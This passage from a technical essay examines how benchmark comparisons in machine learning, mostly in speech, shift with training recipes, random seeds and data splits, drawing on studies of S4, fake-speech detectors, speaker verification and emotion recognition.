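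Amos and colleagues reply that training from scratch gives a misleading picture of what an architecture can do, because people normally pretrain Transformers before using them. They also show that much of S4's success comes from its initial weights, which its designers derived to help it remember distant inputs. On four of the tasks, S4 trained from scratch averaged 82.85% with these weights and 74.33% with random ones, a gap of 8.5 points. After self-pretraining, the averages were 84.47% and 82.75%, a gap of 1.7 points. A model can evidently learn from the data much of what S4's designers built in by hand.

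The objection is right about what the benchmark was meant to measure, but it doesn't justify the familiar 32.4-point gap between S4 and the Transformer. Amos and colleagues eliminated 20.6 of those points by training a better Transformer from scratch, without pretraining.

Another objection is that the extra stage uses more computing time, and that a Transformer trained from scratch might catch up if it trained for longer. Amos and colleagues answer that their from-scratch models had stopped improving. In most runs the network already fitted its training data almost perfectly while its validation score no longer rose. They also ran a test with a fixed total number of epochs, 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and varied the share that went to self-pretraining:

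| Model and task | No self-pretraining | A fifth of the epochs | Two fifths | Three fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Image | 75.04% | 84.45% | 84.95% | 84.32% |
| S4, Image | 87.83% | 87.15% | 87.72% | 87.63% |
| Transformer, Text | 79.08% | 90.20% | 90.56% | 90.65% |
| S4, Text | 87.51% | 89.50% | 89.10% | 88.87% |

With a fifth of the epochs moved to self-pretraining, the Transformer gained 9.4 points on Image and 11.1 on Text, while S4 lost 0.7 on Image and gained 2.0 on Text. This is good evidence that longer training does not explain the Transformer's gain, at least on these two tasks. The tuning may still have been unequal, because self-pretraining adds its own learning rate and batch size to the settings developers can search.

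### Comparing recipes and comparing architectures

Language modelling had been through a similar correction several years earlier. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, had apparently fallen behind newer architectures. Melis and colleagues (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned the LSTM and two newer designs with the same large-scale automatic search. The LSTM outperformed the newer models and set new records on two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2.

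*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reached a similar result independently. Its LSTM beat the previous best perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, by about 1 unit on Penn Treebank and 0.1 on Wikitext-2. One of the models it beat used a far more complex cell designed for the task by automatic search. The paper also notes that Melis and colleagues had slightly modified their LSTM, for example by capping one of its gates, so the old design doesn't fully account for their result either.

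Readers took the earlier papers' scores as evidence that the newer architectures were better, but this required the older architecture to have been trained and tuned equally well. The scores themselves may still have been correct, and the training recipes, including the tuning, may well have been the best available at the time.

On Long Range Arena, S4 as published in 2021 scored far higher than the Transformer as published in 2020. This comparison of two recipes is useful to someone who has to pick one off the shelf. Whether the results also show that S4 is a better architecture for long sequences depends on how both models are trained, since S4 leads by 11.8 points from scratch and by 0.5 after self-pretraining. There may be no single number for the advantage of one architecture over another, so a paper that claims such an advantage should name the training method for which it holds.

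Accuracy is also only one reason to prefer an architecture. Amos and colleagues could not run the Transformer on a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels because it required too much computation. They could run S4 on it, and self-pretraining raised S4's score from 67.82% to 87.11%. Better tuning of the Transformer would not remove this difference in computation.

Researchers who make a claim about architectures usually need to train the baseline themselves and tune it as much as their own model. Melis and colleagues add that papers should report how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters, and should say so if it performs well only within a narrow range of settings. A design that scores well at only one learning rate may be less useful than one that scores slightly lower but works at many.

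## How far a score moves when only the seed changes

Two teams that use the same training recipe, data, tuning and test can still get different scores because their seeds differ. In speech, the spread across seeds ranges from hundredths of a percentage point to tens of points.

### Repeated runs in fake-speech detection

Much of the evidence comes from detectors that decide whether a recording is of a person or a machine. A detector gives each recording a score and accepts it as genuine if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer fakes but rejects more genuine recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes accepted equals the percentage of genuine recordings rejected. A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%.

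Wang and Yamagishi (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection*, trained 36 detectors six times each on ASVspoof 2019 logical access, a standard dataset with an official split. The detectors combined three ways of preparing the sound, three networks and four loss functions. For each detector, the data, the hyperparameters and the type of graphics processor (GPU) stayed the same. These are the six EERs, sorted, for three of the detectors:

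| Detector | EER in six runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest mean of the 36) | 1.92, 2.09, 2.43, 2.50, 2.62, 3.10% | 2.44% |
| B (second-lowest mean) | 2.31, 2.46, 2.64, 2.65, 3.09, 3.11% | 2.71% |
| C (widest spread) | 4.26, 4.32, 4.69, 5.23, 8.55, 14.86% | 6.99% |

Detector A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, which is larger than its 0.27-point lead over B. B scores higher in 10 of the 36 possible pairings of one A run with one B run, so training each detector once would have given a 28% chance of ranking B above A.

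A second group met the same problem with a baseline. Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, retrained RawGAT-ST, an earlier detector of theirs, on the same dataset and found that its EER varied from 1.19% to 2.06% with the seed. They then compared it with their new detector, AASIST, over three seeds each. RawGAT-ST averaged 1.39% with a best run of 1.19%, and AASIST averaged 1.13% with a best run of 0.83%. (Three runs with that mean and that best run can't include one at 2.06%, so the quoted range must cover at least one further run.)

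The paper was unusually careful to report both the mean and the best run, but its main results table, which compares AASIST with 14 published systems, uses only the best run, 0.83%. RawGAT-ST appears there with its published score of 1.06%. Had the table used AASIST's mean of 1.13%, AASIST would have ranked below RawGAT-ST, even though it beat RawGAT-ST in the re-run comparison on both the mean and the best run. The same table lists detector A at 1.92%, the best of its six runs, so anyone who copies that row compares a new model with a score that detector A usually doesn't reach.

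### A 12% gain that depends on the seed

Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Not Invariance*, tested whether extra training objectives help a detector cope with unfamiliar fakes. They trained AASIST3, a later member of the AASIST family, with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and with seven alternatives. Each of the eight objectives had three runs, at seeds 1, 2 and 3. The training data, the optimiser, the four epochs of training and the rule for choosing the final epoch stayed the same. The main score is the average EER over five test collections:

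| Objective | Mean EER | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.9% | 0.2 |
| Cosine consistency | 37.9% | 2.3 |
| NT-Xent (contrastive) | 38.0% | 6.5 |
| Label smoothing | 40.0% | 9.6 |
| GRL (adversarial) | 40.6% | 6.2 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 41.8% | 14.0 |
| DANN (adversarial) | 42.5% | 9.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 44.4% | 9.3 |

At seed 1, the MSE objective scored 30.7% and cross-entropy scored 34.9% (lower is better). A paper with one run per objective could have reported this as a 12% relative improvement. At seed 2, MSE scored 57.5%, the worst result of all 24 runs.

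The MSE objective can hardly explain this, because it is almost the same as cross-entropy. It adds only a small penalty when the network represents two distorted copies of a recording differently. The representations are vectors of length one, so the squared distance between two of them, *a* and *b*, is 2 − 2*a*·*b*. MSE therefore penalises the same thing as the cosine objective. Its weight is half as large, which cancels the factor of 2, but it averages over 160 coordinates, which makes the penalty 160 times weaker. For this reason, Lysikova and colleagues treat the MSE runs as near-repeats of the cross-entropy runs. On that reading, most of the difference between 30.7% and 57.5% is seed variance.

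The three cross-entropy runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on the five-collection average, which would make a gain of 4.2 look enormous. On single test collections, the same runs had standard deviations between 2.2 and 9.0 points. If the scores on each collection had varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would have been about 2.2 points. Instead, each run's high scores on some collections happened to offset its low scores on others. Lysikova and colleagues call the close agreement "a draw", and three runs are too few to show that a recipe is stable.

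Changing the seed moved the EER more than changing the objective did. Depending on the test collection, the median objective's standard deviation across seeds was 6.4 to 11.7 points, while the standard deviation of the eight objective means was 1.3 to 5.6. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of seeds, because a mean of three runs varies less than a single run. But dividing the seed figures by √3 to correct for this still gives about 4 to 7 points, so seeds alone could have produced all the differences between the objectives. No alternative beat cross-entropy at all three seeds. Three alternatives lost at all three, but an objective that made no difference would do so one time in eight.

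Some of the spread came from four of the 24 runs, which failed because the network's output became nearly the same for every recording. These collapsed runs had average EERs of 48% to 53%, which look like ordinary poor results. The researchers found them by measuring how far apart the network placed different recordings in its internal representation. That distance was at most 0.17 in the collapsed runs and at least 1.85 in the rest. Every objective that produced a collapse also trained normally with another seed.

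All these detectors performed poorly by current standards. The training was short, the weights of the extra objectives were untuned, and every objective performed close to chance on one of the five collections. Longer training gives much lower EERs for this family of detectors and may also make them vary less between seeds.

### Four stable runs in speaker verification

Scores varied less in an example from speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Kiwano*, Rouvier and Bousquet (2026) trained a 200-layer network four times on about a million recordings of 5,994 speakers. The runs used the same architecture, hyperparameters and augmentation procedure, and differed only in the initial weights and the order of the data. On tests that resemble the training data, the four average equal error rates (EERs) were 0.74%, 0.77%, 0.78% and 0.80%.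 On three less similar datasets, they were 5.58%, 5.69%, 5.98% and 5.59%. In both cases the standard deviation is about 3% of the mean.

Rouvier and Bousquet conclude that the other differences in their paper come mainly from the designs and training choices and not from chance. For their comparison of four architectures this is convincing, at least on the less similar datasets, where the average EERs are 5.6%, 6.3%, 7.3% and 8.1%. It is much less convincing for their comparison of network depths, with one run per depth:

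| Network | Similar data | Less similar data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers | 0.73% | 5.75% |
| 200 layers | 0.74% | 5.58% |
| 400 layers | 0.78% | 5.48% |
| 600 layers | 0.77% | 5.61% |
| 200 layers, range of four runs | 0.74–0.80% | 5.58–5.98% |

Four runs of one depth with different seeds differ by only 0.06 and 0.40 points in the two columns, but the four depths differ by even less, 0.05 and 0.27. The paper's finding that deeper networks do better on less similar data could therefore be chance. The 200-layer row also reports the best of its four runs in both columns. The mean of the four runs on the less similar data is 5.71%, which would put the 200-layer network behind the 600-layer one.

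### One set of runs, several metrics

The same trained models can be stable on one metric and very unstable on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that accepts speech, to 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks six times, each with a different seed. Every run began from identical weights and used the same data and decoding, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout.

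The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst Common Voice score.

The researchers' main interest was how unequally the model treats groups of speakers. They used two measures, among others. One is a ratio, the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. The other, the normalised gap, is the difference between those two error rates divided by the overall rate. From the spread of the six runs they estimated how many runs each of two systems would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5:

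| Measure | Standard deviation over six seeds | Runs needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised gap, ethnicity | 0.108 | 1 |
| Ratio, gender | 0.193 | 3 |
| Ratio, ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 |
| Ratio, accent | 1.219 | 94 |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the three ratios, because a difference of 0.5 means something different on the normalised gap's scale. The ratios are comparable with one another and require between 3 and 94 runs. Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs are only enough to estimate such numbers to an order of magnitude, and they describe the 94 as "more than anyone will train". A research team therefore can't assume that five seeds will be enough for every column of a results table.

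More test data barely reduces the variation across seeds. When the researchers enlarged the accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from item sampling became nine times smaller, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.273 to 1.219. On the ethnicity test, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95% interval for one run was 1.76 points wide.

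### What separates stable from unstable cases

Dividing each standard deviation by the mean score makes the studies easier to compare:

| System and test | Runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST3 with cross-entropy, five collections | 3 | 0.6% |
| Speech language model, clean LibriSpeech | 6 | 1.1% |
| Speaker verification, similar data | 4 | 3% |
| Speaker verification, less similar data | 4 | 3% |
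| Speech language model, harder LibriSpeech | 6 | 4.7% |
| Fake-speech detector A, ASVspoof 2019 | 6 | 17% |
| Speech language model, Common Voice | 6 | 18.6% |
| AASIST3 with MSE, five collections | 3 | 33% |

In several of these studies, scores vary more between seeds when the test data is unlike the training data. Many different sets of weights do about equally well on the training distribution, but they can differ on other data because training did nothing to make them agree there. This may be why fake-speech detection scores vary so much even on the official split. The ASVspoof 2019 training recordings come from six attack algorithms, and the test recordings come from thirteen, most of them new. Jung, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors*, report a similar pattern for a system that locates fake segments within a recording.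 Over three runs, its EER for whole recordings was 1.31% with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the benchmark it was trained for, and 17.05% with a standard deviation of 6.16 on recordings from another collection.

Unfamiliar data doesn't necessarily make scores vary more between seeds. The speaker-verification network made about seven times as many errors on the datasets less similar to its training data, but its relative spread across seeds stayed at 3%. It had trained for 51 epochs on a very large dataset, whereas AASIST3 had trained for four epochs.

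How much a score varies with the seed can depend on a design detail that would not be shown in a results table. In an appendix, Wang and Yamagishi tested a detector that receives the full range of sound frequencies, with and without a layer that condenses the input and starts from a hand-designed set of filters. The EERs of six runs ranged from 2.37% to 4.37% with the layer and from 8.25% to 69.77% without it.

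More data or longer training doesn't reliably reduce the spread across seeds. Ginjala and colleagues found that it grew by a factor of 1.37 when they increased the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours, and by a factor of 1.20 on their main fairness measure when they trained for three epochs instead of one. It fell on most measures when they increased the data to 960 hours, which also added more varied recordings.

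No study has varied all these factors separately, so the causes are still partly a guess. If a paper doesn't report a standard deviation, one from another paper can't replace it, even within the same field. A large gap between scores is less likely than a small one to come from the seed alone. In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) retrained speech recognisers for Garhwali, a Himalayan language with little recorded data, using five seeds. Two new training objectives showed no advantage over the standard one, but the choice of pretrained model mattered, and the best one scored better than a larger model.

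### A significant difference between two trained models

The usual significance test uses two trained models' answers on the test set to check whether the gap between their scores could have arisen from the choice of test items. If the result is significant, the higher-scoring model would probably also do better on new items of the same kind. The test doesn't measure how much either score would change with a different training seed.

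Reimers and Gurevych argue that researchers wrongly infer from a significant difference between two trained models that one method is better. The significance test treats both sets of weights as fixed, so it doesn't measure how the scores would change if either team trained again, and it can't separate a better method from a better run. When Reimers and Gurevych compared models trained with the same method, the test often correctly detected a difference between them.

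Wang and Yamagishi found the same in speech. They tested every pair of their runs for significance, correcting for the large number of comparisons, and some runs of the same detector differed significantly. A larger test set would make this more common because it reduces item sampling error but not seed variance. Smaller differences between two runs would then be significant.

The test is still useful for choosing between two finished models, such as two downloadable speech recognisers. Showing that a new architecture or loss function is better requires several runs of each method, with each run treated as one observation.

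### Reporting the best of several runs

When a team picks its best run by test score, the size of the selection effect is predictable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score lies above the mean by a number of standard deviations that depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs | Expected advantage of the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
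| 5 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

For error rates, the best run lies below the mean by the same amount. Detector A has a mean of 2.44% and a standard deviation of 0.42, so its best score of six runs should be about 2.44 − 1.27 × 0.42 = 1.91%. The actual best was 1.92%.

The advantage of reporting the best run grows slowly with the number of runs, but even the first few matter. If a team trains a model ten times and compares its best run with a published score from a single run of an equally good model, the expected gap is 1.54 standard deviations. With detector A's spread, that would be 0.64 points of EER, while the systems ranked fifth to tenth in the AASIST results table are all within 0.33 points of each other.

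If the two recipes are equally good, the best of ten new runs will probably beat a single published run. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new model wins with probability 10/11, or 91%. With five new runs, the probability is 5/6, or 83%. These probabilities hold for any shape of score distribution, as long as there are no ties.

The sizes in the table depend on scores being normally distributed. Detector C has four runs between 4.26% and 5.23% and two much worse ones. Its standard deviation is 4.2 points, so the formula would predict a best run of about 1.7%, far below the actual 4.26%. When an unlucky seed can make a run fail but a lucky one improves it only slightly, the standard deviation mostly reflects the failures, and the individual scores are more informative than any correction.

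Picking the run by its validation score leaves a smaller bias. If validation and test scores are jointly normal with a correlation of *r*, the expected advantage on the test set is *r* times the figure in the table. For ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.46 standard deviations. The seed that was best on LibriSpeech and worst on Common Voice suggests that the correlation can even be negative when the two sets contain different kinds of data.

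One can defend this kind of selection as part of the method, much as Bethard treats the seed as one more hyperparameter. The defence is sound if the baseline also gets ten attempts and the paper states the number. That number should include abandoned runs as well as those in the final table, and it is rarely available for a copied score.

### What a shared seed matches

Some papers train both models with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and subtract one model's score from the other's for each seed. How much seed variation this cancels depends on what the seed controls in the program and how similar the models are.

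If the program draws the data split from the seed, two models run with the same seed get the same split, and the shared difficulty of the items cancels in the difference between their scores. The seed can also give both models the same order of training items, but only if the program shuffles the data with a separate random number generator. Many programs use one generator for everything. If one network has a larger first layer, initializing its weights uses more random numbers, so every later step, including the shuffling, gets different numbers.

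Networks with different shapes can't start from the same weights even with the same seed, so a lucky start for one doesn't make a lucky start for the other any more likely.

Matching seeds may not help, even when two models share an architecture. The MSE and cross-entropy versions of AASIST3 had the same detector network and nearly the same objective, yet their EERs differed by more than 22 points at seed 2. MSE was 4.2 points better at seed 1 and about 2 points worse at seed 3. Subtracting the scores seed by seed removed almost none of the variation.

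Ginjala and colleagues found a case where a seed did have similar effects across versions of a model. They trained their speech model at three levels of audio compression, using the same three seeds at each level. Versions that shared a seed started from identical weights. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the normalised ethnicity gap, and the compression level for 8.3%. A seed that produced a large gap at one level tended to do so at the others, so subtracting results seed by seed would remove much of the noise. For gender and age, compression accounted for most of the variation. Researchers can check whether pairing by seed helps in their own data by comparing the standard deviation of the paired differences with that of unpaired ones.

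Two training runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and for some operations the order in which they finish varies from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

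Ginjala and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for the cause of their seed variance. With dropout turned off, 78% of the standard deviation on their main measure remained. The order of the data is the obvious remaining explanation, but they had not forced the GPU to use a fixed order of operations, so they could not rule out rounding. Wang and Yamagishi describe their results as reproducible with the same seed and the same GPU environment. A team can measure the variation that the seed doesn't control by training twice with the same seed.

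## How far a score moves when the data split changes

A new split can change a score by chance or systematically. If two teams each split a dataset at random, they test on different items, so their scores differ by chance. If one team instead keeps all test speakers out of the training data, its test is harder, and averaging over more splits would not remove the resulting difference in scores.

### Chance variation between random splits

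Part-of-speech taggers label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers usually compare English taggers on one standard split of the newspaper articles in the Penn Treebank. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each reported to have set a record on this split. Three would not compile or run. When retrained on the standard split, the other six came close to their published accuracies and ranked in the same order as published. Gorman and Bedrick then trained and tested these six on twenty random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They did the same on OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new labels.

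On each split they applied McNemar's test, which counts only the words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If the taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of these words. Running twenty tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test.

| Older and newer tagger | Accuracy on the standard split | Penn Treebank: random splits with a significant win for the newer | OntoNotes: the same |
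|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 96.46%, 97.14% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 97.14%, 97.22% | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 97.22%, 97.35% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 97.35%, 97.42% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 97.42%, 97.74% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the ranking held, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. That lead was 0.13 points on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, where it was significant and larger than two of the leads that held up on that corpus. The correction partly explains this. Stanford scored below LAPOS on only two of the twenty Penn Treebank splits, so it may have a real advantage that is too small for the stricter test to detect. But on OntoNotes it scored below LAPOS on fourteen splits. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that researchers have collectively overfitted to the standard split, partly because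 papers that don't improve on earlier results for that split are rarely published.

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, retrained the same taggers with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and repeated this twenty times. They estimated an 82% probability that LAPOS and Stanford are practically equivalent. However, they treated differences of up to about 0.2 points as equivalent, so even the original lead of 0.13 points would have fallen within that range.

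The size of the variation depends on the system. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, trained three named-entity recognisers, which find names of people, places and the like, on ten random splits of OntoNotes. The F-score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the system finds:

| System | Mean F-score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Range |
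|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 88.34 | 0.37 | 87.77 | 89.09 | 1.3 |
| spaCy | 90.77 | 1.17 | 87.98 | 92.19 | 4.2 |
| Spark NLP | 90.04 | 0.20 | 89.60 | 90.41 | 0.8 |

SpaCy has the highest mean, but its score on its worst split is below Stanza's average, so a team that used only that split might have ranked spaCy last. In a paired t-test over all ten splits, spaCy and Spark NLP did not differ significantly, and both were significantly better than Stanza. Each split required a new training run, so some of the spread in scores may be seed variance.

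Both studies shuffled individual sentences, so sentences from the same article ended up in both training and test data. Gorman and Bedrick think this is why their taggers scored slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one. In the standard split, for example, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the whole test set. The effect is small for taggers but can be very large in speech.

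### Familiar voices in the test set

IEMOCAP is a widely used dataset for speech emotion recognition, the task of identifying a speaker's emotion from a recording. It contains about twelve hours of scripted and improvised conversation by ten actors, with one man and one woman in each of its five sessions. Researchers usually keep four classes (neutral, sad, angry, and happy merged with excited), which leaves 5,531 clips, or about 550 per actor. IEMOCAP has no official test set, so each team has to make its own split.

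If a team picks a random fifth of the clips for testing, about 440 clips of each actor stay in the training data. The model can learn how each of these ten people sounds when angry or sad. Its score then measures how well it recognises emotions in voices it was trained on, whereas most real users' voices would be new to it.

A speaker-separated split keeps the test speakers out of the training data. On IEMOCAP, teams hold out either one session at a time, which gives five folds, or one speaker at a time, which gives ten. Holding out one speaker can still leave that speaker's voice in the training data. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark covering six emotion datasets, notes that people in these conversations often talk over each other, so a clip of one actor may contain the partner's voice. It therefore keeps both partners on the same side of the split.

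Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, collected published IEMOCAP results. Four models appear with both kinds of split. Three of them build on HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, speech models that learned from unlabelled recordings:

| Model | Random split | Speaker-separated split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with speaker normalisation | 81.0% | 74.2% | 6.8 |
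| HuBERT, fine-tuned | 79.58% | 73.01% | 6.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 77.47% | 70.99% | 6.5 |
| Emotion model combined with a speech recogniser | 75.5% | 68.63% | 6.9 |

Comparing the last model's score on a random split with the first model's score on a speaker-separated split would show the last model winning by 1.3 points. When both models are scored on the same kind of split, the last model loses by about 5.5 points.

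The differences are so similar that subtracting 6.7 points from any random-split score may look like a reasonable correction. Experiments on other datasets show that it isn't. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven emotion-recognition models from five papers with both kinds of split, and accuracy fell by anything from 6.9 to 63.1 points when they held out the test speakers. Here are two of the models:

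| Dataset | Speakers | EmoFormer, random | EmoFormer, separated | wav2vec 2.0, random | wav2vec 2.0, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 91.5% | 55.2% | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EMO-DB | 10 | 93.4% | 64.2% | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| SAVEE | 4 | 89.1% | 29.6% | 84.4% | 58.8% |

The type of split can change which model scores higher. EmoFormer, which is trained only on the emotion dataset, beats the wav2vec 2.0 model on RAVDESS and SAVEE when the splits are random, but loses badly on both when the splits separate speakers.

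Familiar voices probably don't account for the whole drop. EmoFormer's developers made altered copies of the clips before splitting, so with random splits some test clips were near-duplicates of training clips. The wav2vec 2.0 model used no such copies. On SAVEE, setting aside one speaker for testing and one for validation also leaves only two for training, which will make the model worse. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), a study of detecting depression from speech, held the amount of training data constant and still found substantially higher scores when speakers overlapped.

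### Familiar sentences

Separating speakers between training and test data isn't always enough. In *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024) divided IEMOCAP into folds in three ways: at random, by speaker, and by both speaker and script. They tested one model that used only the sound and another that used only the transcript.

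Random folds inflated the sound model's scores, but separating the scripts as well as the speakers made little further difference. The text model's scores were inflated both with random folds and with folds that separated only the speakers, because different actors perform the same scripts and the model could learn which lines are angry. Once the scripts were separated too, the text and sound models had about the same average recall (the share of clips recognised, averaged over the four emotions), at 55.2% and 56.0%. Earlier papers had found text well ahead of sound. The best size for the text model also depended on the kind of fold.

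Even a model that receives only sound can benefit from familiar sentences. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, used a Japanese dataset in which 100 speakers each read the same 200 sentences. Each sentence belongs to one emotion, so a model that recognises the sentence has the answer. With 14,400 training clips in every case, accuracy was as follows:

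| Kept out of the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither test speakers nor test sentences | 89.40% |
| Test speakers | 86.64% |
| Test sentences | 62.35% |
| Both | 70.65% |

Holding out the speakers lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, while holding out the sentences lowered it by 27. Yet accuracy was higher with both held out than with only the sentences held out. Atmaja and Sasou suggest that the model may learn more in that case, but the test sets may be a simpler explanation. Each test set has 400 clips, and 100 people read each sentence, so the test set with only the sentences held out contains four sentences. The one with both held out must contain more, and four sentences could easily be unusually hard. The reported standard error of 0.93 points for the 62.35% doesn't include this uncertainty, because every repetition used the same test set.

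### Reproducing the published IEMOCAP results

Antoniou and colleagues recommend one protocol for everyone: the four usual classes, all 5,531 clips, and ten folds with one test speaker, one validation speaker and eight training speakers. They tried to reproduce nine papers with public code and managed to get accuracies for six under this protocol:

| Model | Published accuracy | How the authors measured it | Accuracy in the review |
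|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task wav2vec 2.0 | 78.15% | Ten folds by speaker | 78.15% |
| Light-SERNet | 70.23% | Ten folds by speaker | 71.43% |
| Co-attention network | 71.64% | Ten folds by speaker | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 | 73.01% and 70.99% | Ten folds by speaker | 69.61% |
| TRILLsson | 73.2% | One session as the test set | 68.05% |
| GLAM | 73.70% | Random folds, "happy" clips left out | 63.82% |

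The review counts the first five as reproducible. The exact match in the first row is for a model whose developers had published the trained weights. Retraining the next three gave scores between 1.2 points above and 3.4 points below the published ones, so a gap of a point or two is uncertain even when a score has been successfully reproduced.

GLAM's code gave nearly the published accuracy when Antoniou and colleagues followed the original protocol. Accuracy fell almost 10 points when they switched to their own protocol, which both adds the "happy" clips and separates the speakers, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. The code for the remaining three papers did not run.

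Smaller changes to the split also affect the score. The co-attention network scored 69.80% with five folds and 71.64% with ten, probably because each training set in the ten-fold split includes more speakers. Some papers test only on the improvised conversations. GLAM scored 81.18% on those and 71.44% on the scripted ones.

### The dispute over random splits

Gorman and Bedrick recommend comparing systems on several random splits. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues object in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits overestimate how well systems will perform in use. They tested models for seven language tasks on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the day after the training data ended. They also tried adversarial splits, which make the test items as different as possible from the training items.

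In one task, a model had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On random splits it avoided 81% of the errors that guessing would produce, compared with 71% on adversarial splits and 45% on new samples. For four of the seven tasks, even the adversarial splits overestimated performance on new samples. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independent test sets, and recommend deliberately biased splits only when new data is unavailable.

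They also found a case in which the ranking changed. Removing the last layer of their part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new articles from 0.927 to 0.930. They acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain their tagging results, so this reversal is weaker evidence than EmoFormer's on RAVDESS, where the labels stayed the same.

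Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, favour random splits for speech recognition in languages with little recorded data. They held out each speaker in turn and compared the word error rates with those from an equal number of random splits:

| Language | Speakers | Held-out speakers: mean | Standard deviation | Random splits: mean | Standard deviation |
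|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | 27 | 32.55% | 12.99 | 31.99% | 1.05 |
| Wolof | 18 | 28.91% | 5.99 | 28.43% | 0.36 |
| Iban | 23 | 16.92% | 3.80 | 14.35% | 0.57 |

For Fongbe, the error rates for the easiest and hardest speakers were 54.74 points apart. The score on a benchmark that holds out one fixed speaker could therefore depend heavily on which speaker that is, while any single random split would come close to the average. Adversarial splits didn't reliably make the test harder, since they raised the mean error rate for Fongbe to 39.74% but lowered it for Wolof and Iban.

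This is a good argument against testing on one or two speakers, but a weaker one for random splits. A random test set mixes clips from many speakers, so easy and hard voices average out and the score is precise for these 27 people. The standard deviation of 13 points is more informative about how the system would do for a 28th. Familiar voices seem to matter much less here than in emotion recognition. The two means are nearly equal for Fongbe and for Wolof, although for Iban the random splits gave an error rate about 15% lower.

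Liu and Dorr (2024) later tested whether model rankings carry over to new data in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They trained four models in 19 languages to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They set some words aside, split the rest randomly or adversarially, and checked whether the models ranked in the same order on the words set aside. Rankings from random splits held more consistently than those from adversarial splits. But the words set aside came from the same dataset, so this doesn't answer the objection about new sources.

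These researchers are partly answering different questions:

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which recipe does better on more data like the benchmark's | Several random splits, the same for both recipes |
| How well a system will work for new speakers | Speaker-separated splits in which every speaker has a turn in the test set |
| How well it will work on a new source or a later date | Samples from that source or date, or biased splits as a rough substitute |

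They still disagree about how far to trust a ranking from random splits outside the dataset. EmoFormer's results show that such a ranking may not hold even for new speakers reading the same material. A paper that claims its model is better for new users should therefore test on new speakers, even though the scores will be noisier.

### Publishing several fixed splits

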